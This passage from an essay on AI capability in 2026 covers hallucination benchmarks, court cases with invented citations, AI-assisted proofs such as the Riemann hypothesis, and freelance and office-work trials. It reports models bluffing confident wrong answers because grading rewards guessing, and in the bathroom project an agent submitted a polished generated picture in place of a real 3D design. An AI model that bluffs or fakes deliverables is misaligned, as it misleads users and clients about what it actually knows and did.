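|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(Average points for answering. "I don't know" always scores 0.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers keep whatever raises such scores, so they end up favouring models that bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so RLHF can also reward a fluent invention more than an admission of ignorance.

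Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grading in a follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, then added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it finds that the two answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

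| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The safeguard reduced GPT-5's wrong answers per hundred questions from 44 to 14 and its right answers from 49 to 42. Most users would accept that trade, but GPT-5's score would have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

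The researchers also told the models how each answer would be scored. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not nearly often enough. When the scoring was equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Grading may have taught the models to bluff, but explaining the new rules did not undo it. The models were also overconfident, and a model can't decline the right questions if it can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

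### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) say they have proved that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design, training or data. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Every model is a computer program, and all the models of a given kind can be listed, as can all possible questions. The proof then defines the correct answer to the first question to be different from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question to be different from the second model's, and so on.

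| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| The "truth" | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is mathematically sound, but it has little relevance to real models. It defines the correct answers to differ from whatever the models answer, and there is no sign that the facts of medicine or law depend on models' answers in this way. The argument would also apply to any human expert whose answers a program could reproduce, so it can't show that people have an advantage.

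Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, object that infinitely many errors can still be vanishingly rare. For example, a model that fails only on questions longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many questions, none of which anyone will ask. They prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small. They don't show that any real collection of data is good enough, so their proof doesn't guarantee anything about actual models either. It does show that if a model often hallucinates in practice, the cause is its data or training, not the limit established by Xu's theorem.

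The theorem also assumes that the model answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that once it answers any question outside its training data, it is wrong in some possible world. That is true, but a user only cares about the actual world. Xu and colleagues also accept that the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside sources of knowledge, as most chatbots now can.

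Their list of problems that current models can't solve is more concrete. One problem is to write out every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, so neither a model nor a person could finish. The correct response is to say that there are too many strings to write out.

Kalai and colleagues describe a machine that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it responds "I don't know" to anything it can't answer with them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues more generally that models can avoid hallucinations by abstaining, but that their accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

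The database machine is reliable only because it answers so few questions. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work finding that, for a broad class of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This result concerns the variety of a model's output, not the number of tasks it can do, but anyone who wants a model to be both reliable and very broad faces a similar tension. Search helps, but it doesn't correct miscalculations, and when it finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

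### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong guesses. Its expert-level questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis runs the test and replaced the original 6,000 questions with a harder set of 3,000 in October 2026.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

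wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate differs from the share of the model's answers that are false, though the two are easy to confuse.

In fall 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and 11% for its sister model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A model with a 59% rate that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and it declines or is partly right on the remaining 16. If it declines all 16, it has given 84 answers, and 28% of them are wrong. With a 4% rate and the same 60 correct answers, it would give fewer than two wrong answers.

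A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A knowledgeable model can also have a high rate and make few mistakes. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and has a 59% rate makes about 6 errors, while one that gets 20 right and has an 11% rate makes about 9.

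Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed the figure to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. Neither figure contradicts the 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from a different test.

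Google's models are the best evidence that training can reduce bluffing. Gemini 3 Pro had a bluffing rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 11% within about a year of Gemini 3 Pro.

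Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the original questions right, so its 88% rate implies about 39 wrong answers per hundred. Carbon's published scores imply that it gets about 59% of the harder set right and 5% wrong. Google's models used to almost never decline a question. They now decline or only partly answer more than a third of them, and the share they get right has not dropped. This is hard to reconcile with the view that hallucination is built into the method.

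Other developers have made different choices. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its rivals in the spring of 2026 but said "I don't know" less often. Incentives are starting to change. Artificial Analysis now gives avoiding hallucination a 5% weight in its main index of model intelligence, and accuracy on the same test a 10% weight.

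### The price of a mistake

People misremember and bluff too, so a model can make mistakes and still be superhuman, as long as its record is better than the best specialist's. Which record is better depends on how serious the mistakes are.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience in the fall, with 68% right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. The table compares it with Gemini 4 Carbon and with an imaginary specialist who answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets one wrong, and declines the rest.

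| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Imaginary specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 50 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 41 |

Fable scores highest if mistakes carry no penalty, which is nearly the case when someone wants ideas for a quiz. Carbon scores highest if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains. With a penalty of 3 or more, the specialist scores higher than both, even though it has the least knowledge. A penalty of 3 seems low for a mistake about a drug dose or the load limit of a lift.

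Showing that a model is superhuman at answering questions therefore requires scores from specialists who answer in their own fields and are as free to decline as the model is. The specialists and the model should also have the tools they would normally use, since a lawyer would look up a statute before quoting it. AA-Omniscience ranks models against one another, so it can't show whether any of them is superhuman. Most exams with human scores give no credit for declining, so they measure only the first row of the table.

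### False citations in court

Observing real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about filings that contained AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that don't exist. In an early example from 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000.

The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal-software vendor Vaquill (2026) reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

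These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The 2,184 cases could be one in a hundred such filings or one in a hundred thousand. The count could also grow even if models improved. If models invented citations half as often but four times as many people used them for filings, the count would double. Courts may also have become better at spotting false citations, but eDiscovery Today doubts this explains much of the rise, since better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024.

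The count also omits false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer caught before filing. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. In each case, a model made an error and a person didn't check it.

The list does show that invented citations have persisted through several generations of models, even though lawyers have strong reasons to avoid them. They are also one of the easier problems to fix. A program can look up whether a cited case exists, and Kalai and Vempala's argument suggests that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references to documents that others mention often. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is much harder.

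### Where people expect a model to succeed

These lawyers probably expected that a model that could write a convincing legal argument could also cite real cases. That would be a sensible inference about a human colleague. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make such inferences about models.

Researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, but when they did, the changes were consistent enough for a small language model to predict.

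The researchers then used the predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes mattered a lot, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

A stronger model can give wrong answers more often in practice than a weaker one, even if it can answer every question the weaker one can. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the second model solve an advanced calculus problem, the same user gives it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, and it gets a third of them wrong.

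The survey was artificial because people saw a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas someone who uses a model every day has many chances to learn its weaknesses. The models are also now more than two years old. But the programmers in METR's trial misjudged whether AI was saving them time, which suggests that practice doesn't always correct people's expectations. Expectations may also be getting harder to form. A model that can prove a new theorem but sometimes miscounts the mugs in a photograph has no human counterpart, so experience with colleagues is a poor guide to it.

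How much a model helps depends partly on whether its users can tell where it fails. That is much easier when the model reliably declines tasks it can't do. Users wouldn't need to know this about a model that was superhuman at every task, since they could give it any task.

### What "I don't know" leaves undone

Training incentives explain hallucination to the extent that models bluff, and Google's results suggest that much of the bluffing can be eliminated. But a model that declines a question the best specialist can answer still performs worse than the specialist, though it does less harm than it would by answering wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave only 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, which is a small problem for the claim of superhuman breadth, but it also declined or only partly answered 36 or so, which is a bigger problem.

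For questions of fact, this second problem also looks solvable. A model with a good search tool can look up many of the answers it doesn't remember, as specialists do. It can decline to answer when its search fails, and the theory doesn't imply that people must do better.

Hallucination is harder to reduce on tasks where answers can't easily be checked. To train a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, developers need to know when it was wrong, and they can rarely tell when the task is advising someone on whether to settle a lawsuit or move an elderly parent into care. Good advisers learn when to say "I'm not sure" from years of seeing how such decisions turn out. On these tasks, hallucination, or at least misplaced confidence, remains a barrier to superhuman performance, and in a long project with many such decisions, an early mistake can affect many later ones.

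## New results in mathematics, computing and science: case reports of superhuman work

In 2026, models whose work could be checked by a program began to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Unlike advice about a lawsuit, a formal proof can be checked automatically at every step, so it doesn't matter how many wrong proofs a model produces before a correct one.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of these results to May, when an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Its agents took 88 hours and drew on earlier human research, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). In October, the company released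 706 significant results at once. The problem in Williams's title was solved on 20 November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x, and the Riemann hypothesis limits how wrong the estimate can be. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every x from 2,657 upwards,

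error < √x × ln x / (8π).

| x | Primes up to x | Error of the estimate | Limit under the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 130 | 550 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 1,701 | about 26,000 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 | about 1.1 million |

The errors found so far are well within the limit, but counting primes cannot prove that they always will be. The estimate is too high at every x for which anyone has counted the primes, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. The smallest known x where it is too low is near 10³¹⁶, which is far too large for anyone to count the primes below it.

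In 1859, Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeros of a particular function, the inputs at which it equals zero. Apart from some harmless ones, each zero adds to the count of primes a wave that grows roughly like x^r, where r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the zero. The hypothesis says that r is exactly ½ for all of these infinitely many zeros. Before 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with r arbitrarily close to 1. An OpenAI paper ruled them out by proving the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", and human experts have since worked through the argument, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports.

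Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with Claude. The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler related problem, which involves counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

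Taking derivatives reveals repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the pair worked around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a toy problem, and guided Claude to a setting where they might work for the real one. In that setting, the pair tried to imitate repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain for numbers up to X should have √X links, which is a million links when X is a trillion. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline in his note covers less than six weeks, starting with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method.

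Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from stated axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, that the theorem it proves is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 175,187 modules that passed and finds that the proof assumes only three standard axioms. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

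People can't yet follow the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It would take about 60,000 pages to write out (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said that Alpöge's summary "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

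### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two open problems in linear programming. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming finds the best plan when the costs and limits are all simple sums. A farmer might use it to find the cheapest mix of feeds with enough protein and fibre.

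The allowed plans form a shape with flat faces and as many dimensions as there are quantities to choose. If a best plan exists, there is usually one at a corner. The simplex method, a standard technique, therefore moves along the edges from corner to corner until it can't improve the plan. How long this takes depends partly on how many edges apart two corners can be. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed that this distance is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, the limit is 6 − 3 = 3 edges, which is the distance between opposite corners.

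Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that needs 5% more steps than Hirsch conjectured. Mathematicians then asked whether the number of steps stays below some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions, such as the square or the cube. OpenAI's model constructed shapes for which no polynomial is large enough, and Lean verified the proof. Therefore, no method that only walks along edges can be fast on every problem. Huiberts adds that the practical relevance is limited because the smallest such shape apparently has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions and real simplex software takes many shortcuts.

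The other result is a new algorithm for linear programming. Fast methods have existed for decades, but they need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the data have more digits. OpenAI's model found a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, whose step count depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Given the Hirsch result, the algorithm must do something other than walk along edges.

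Mathematicians had tried hard to settle the Hirsch question. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the combinatorialist Gil Kalai (2026) describes two open online collaborations he ran, one on the Hirsch question in 2010 and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns of overlap in large collections of sets. Neither group succeeded, but OpenAI's November papers settled both questions. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the company hasn't disclosed the model's instructions, its computing time or how much people steered it.

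### The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, so 12 is always 2 × 2 × 3. This fails in some larger number systems. If we also include √−5, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. Each such system has a "class group", a finite set with its own kind of multiplication, that measures how badly unique factorization fails.

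In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made conjectures about the statistics of these groups. One concerns the number of elements in a group that give 1 when raised to the fifth power. This number is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5, and they conjectured that its average over all systems built from the square root of a negative number is exactly 2. The average would be 2, for example, if a quarter of the groups had five such elements and the rest had one.

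Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the matching statement for third powers in 1971. For fifth powers, nobody could show that the average stays finite, let alone that it equals 2, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The best earlier bound, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly as the fourth root of the range considered, or to about 1,000 for a range of a trillion.

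Google DeepMind proved the fifth-power case in December 2026 with two systems of cooperating agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, that run on an internal version of Gemini 4. The number theorist Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers credit Cogentic with generating the arguments. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, which accepted them.

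### Codes, ciphers and hurricanes

Outside pure mathematics, agents have broken records in factoring. RSA encryption relies on very large numbers being hard to factor, and the public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits 16 days later with Claude. By the usual estimate for the best known method, the 896-bit number takes six or seven times as much work as the 829-bit one. Anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors.

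The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle, but they didn't invent a new way to factor. Specialists could presumably have done the same work, so the records are better evidence of fast, competent engineering than of ideas that people lacked.

In the same season, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers. According to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that most of those on the list had been solved with AI since mid-September. A solution to a reasonably long cipher is easy to recognize, because a wrong key almost never produces readable text. However, some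 of the ciphers may have gone unsolved mainly because few people had tried them, which is a less plausible explanation for the Riemann hypothesis.

AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind model predicts storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) found that, up to early September, the model beat the US National Hurricane Center's official storm track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. The model is specialized for weather, so its success is not evidence about what language models can do.

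### What a single discovery proves

A system trained on human text produced the strongly polynomial algorithm, and nobody had known one before. That single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that such training confines a system to what people already know, at least for models that have also gone through reinforcement learning and can test their ideas. The mathematical results don't show that pretraining alone would be enough, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes very rare successes common.

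The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted by Quanta Magazine, noted that OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution. People also solve hard problems by recombining existing ideas, which a sceptic might say is all the models did. In March, in an interview that Williams cites, Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Joining Stepanov's method to theta lifts looks like such a connection. These results are a large step beyond the fictional-world experiment, in which a small model could combine facts from different experts only about a third of the time.

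The Riemann proof is less clearly a case of a *model* outdoing the best specialists. Quanta Magazine writes that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge and Claude together did what no one else had done, and either might have failed alone. The Hirsch and Cohen–Lenstra results are probably better evidence about the models themselves, although the Hirsch result is hard to judge because OpenAI hasn't said how much people steered the model.

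### The attempts nobody counts

Like the accounts of code rewrites, these reports leave out the failures. OpenAI's models succeeded 71% of the time if they attempted 1,000 problems to get the 706 results of October, but only 0.7% of the time if they attempted 100,000. The published papers would be the same in either case, but the difference would matter a great deal to an employer deciding whether to rely on such a model.

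One failure did become public in August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it found a new result on a related question. All 650 ideas from its first session had failed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The hypothesis had a proof three months later, so reported failures, like low exam scores, can quickly go out of date.

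Selection also affects which problems get solved, since models may solve the famous ones that happen to suit them while the rest get no headlines. Yudkowsky's reply, quoted by Mowshowitz, is that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. That is a good reply, because the problem was chosen before anyone knew the outcome. But it covers only one problem, and P versus NP, which is just as famous among computer scientists, was still open in late November. Tomokiyo's list comes closer to giving a success rate, because it existed before the models tried it, and they solved most of its entries.

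The reports also omit costs, apart from a few partial figures such as the 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, which don't include the number of agents running. Almost any price is acceptable for a theorem that people wanted for 167 years, but for ordinary specialist work, a system that needs thousands of attempts might cost more than the specialist.

### Are these fields special?

A model that rarely succeeds can still be useful if its answers can be checked reliably. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to find one correct argument among about a thousand wrong ones, many of them convincing. The same model would therefore look superhuman at mathematics but useless at a task where it had the same chance of success and there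 was no way to check the answers.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks we will remember November 2026 as the moment AI overtook people in arguably the hardest thing the human mind does. Even if that is right, what is hardest for people need not be hardest for models. Williams suggests that models might solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

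Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which may be a large category, because people can make many tasks testable. In mathematics, human referees used to take months to check a major proof. A program can now do it in a day, but volunteers first had to spend years translating definitions into Lean. Weather forecasting suited machine learning because forecasters had decades of records, so developers could train a model on past storms and immediately check its forecasts against what had happened. Banks have similar records of loans, and hospitals have similar records of treatments.

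Weather records can be used to check any forecast, because a storm takes the same path whatever the forecast was. But a hospital's records show only how patients did with the treatment they received, not how they would have done with the treatment the model recommends. Finding that out requires a trial, which takes time and puts people at risk. Data from past trials helps where it exists, and a good simulation could help more, but nobody has a simulation of a patient as trustworthy as the proof checker Lean.

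Tests can also miss part of a task. A program can confirm that a wedding plan stays within budget and seats everyone, but a model trained on that check could still plan a dreary wedding. Similarly, Lean verified that the Riemann proof is correct, but mathematicians also hope to learn from a proof why the result is true. Alpöge admits that he made no effort to keep the proof short, so its unreadability is weak evidence that Claude couldn't explain it better. But no program scores explanations, and people are still waiting for one in this case.

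## Trials on real jobs, at a desk and with robots

To measure how well models do most paid work, researchers have to ask people to judge the results. In 2023, researchers from Harvard and other universities ran an early large trial of this kind at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), introduced the phrase "jagged frontier".

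### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The trial involved 758 consultants. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it.

About half of the consultants did 18 small jobs for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking up a product for a neglected group of customers. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the jobs, worked 25.1% faster and got quality ratings more than 40% higher than those without it. Consultants who had scored below average on a preliminary task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the rest.

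The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential. The spreadsheets seemed to favour one brand, but notes from interviews with staff contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it. Graders still rated the AI users' written advice more highly.

A consultant would probably find the shoe jobs and the brand case about equally ordinary, which is why the frontier is jagged. But the researchers designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment shows that such tasks existed in 2023 but not how common they were. It also measured people using a model, so it can't show how the model would have done alone.

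### Freelance projects at a client's standard

A more recent test gives AI agents whole freelance projects to complete on their own. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on Upwork. Each of the 240 projects consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

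The agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. Each project gets up to three verdicts, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. They were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so Manus did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones. The judges found 45.6% of all the agents' submissions poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and 17.6% had corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

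The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each rejected a random 97% of projects would agree about as often. Better evidence of the judges' reliability comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who rechecked every project the judges had accepted and re-examined 50 random projects without finding one that the judges had wrongly rejected.

In November 2025, Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that agents couldn't yet automate people's jobs but that things could look very different in five years. The best score rose about sixfold over the next eight months.

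| Agent's model | Published by | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |

The last three figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* report 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder says the judges had scored only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the judges probably scored the remaining 22 projects later. In late July, 15.80% was the top score on the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the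 best current models may do better.

Part of the rise came from better working conditions. In 2025 the agents that operated a desktop had an hour per project by default, and an average submission cost $2.34 to produce. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their work as a demanding client would. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the early conditions had understated what models could do. But they report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software. So better models probably account for most of the later increase.

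Under the new budgets, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and about one in six of its results was acceptable. If it always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would cost about $950 including the failed attempts, which is more than the freelancers charged on average. The client would also have to pay someone to find the acceptable results. The actual cost is lower because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it.

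### An engagement ring and a fake bathroom

One client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring, with its rectangular emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one, which is pointed at both ends. The client also wanted realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold, and supplied a photograph and a table of measurements.

Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety still considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were rounded and looked low-effort. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs to protect the tips of a marquise stone, which chip easily, so a jeweller would notice the rounded ones even if a casual viewer might not.

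In another project, the client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was untextured and misshapen.

Fakes like this help explain why the researchers still rely on human judges. They built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened both submissions and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work, and tuned it to match the human verdicts on four earlier systems. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that human judges accepted, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the human figure of 8.33%. It did rank the models in nearly the right order.

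A judge can catch the fake bathroom only by opening the 3D file in the right program and looking around, and agents are still bad at using such programs. This is a problem for training as well as testing, because a model trained to satisfy this judge could learn to make attractive pictures of bathrooms it hadn't designed.

The Center also tried to calculate time horizons from the results but couldn't, because the models' success rate didn't fall on tasks that take humans longer. If anything, it rose slightly. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took minutes to make some digital art that takes a person hours. METR's trend in time horizons therefore can't be used to predict when agents will be able to do this kind of work.

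### Office work in a blind comparison

Models look much more capable on GDPval, a test from OpenAI that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues introduced in *GDPval* (2025). They started with the nine industries that contribute most to US output and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and also did the tasks themselves, taking about seven hours per task on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer, using a price list and international health standards.

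Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the human's work with the model's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. When the test came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

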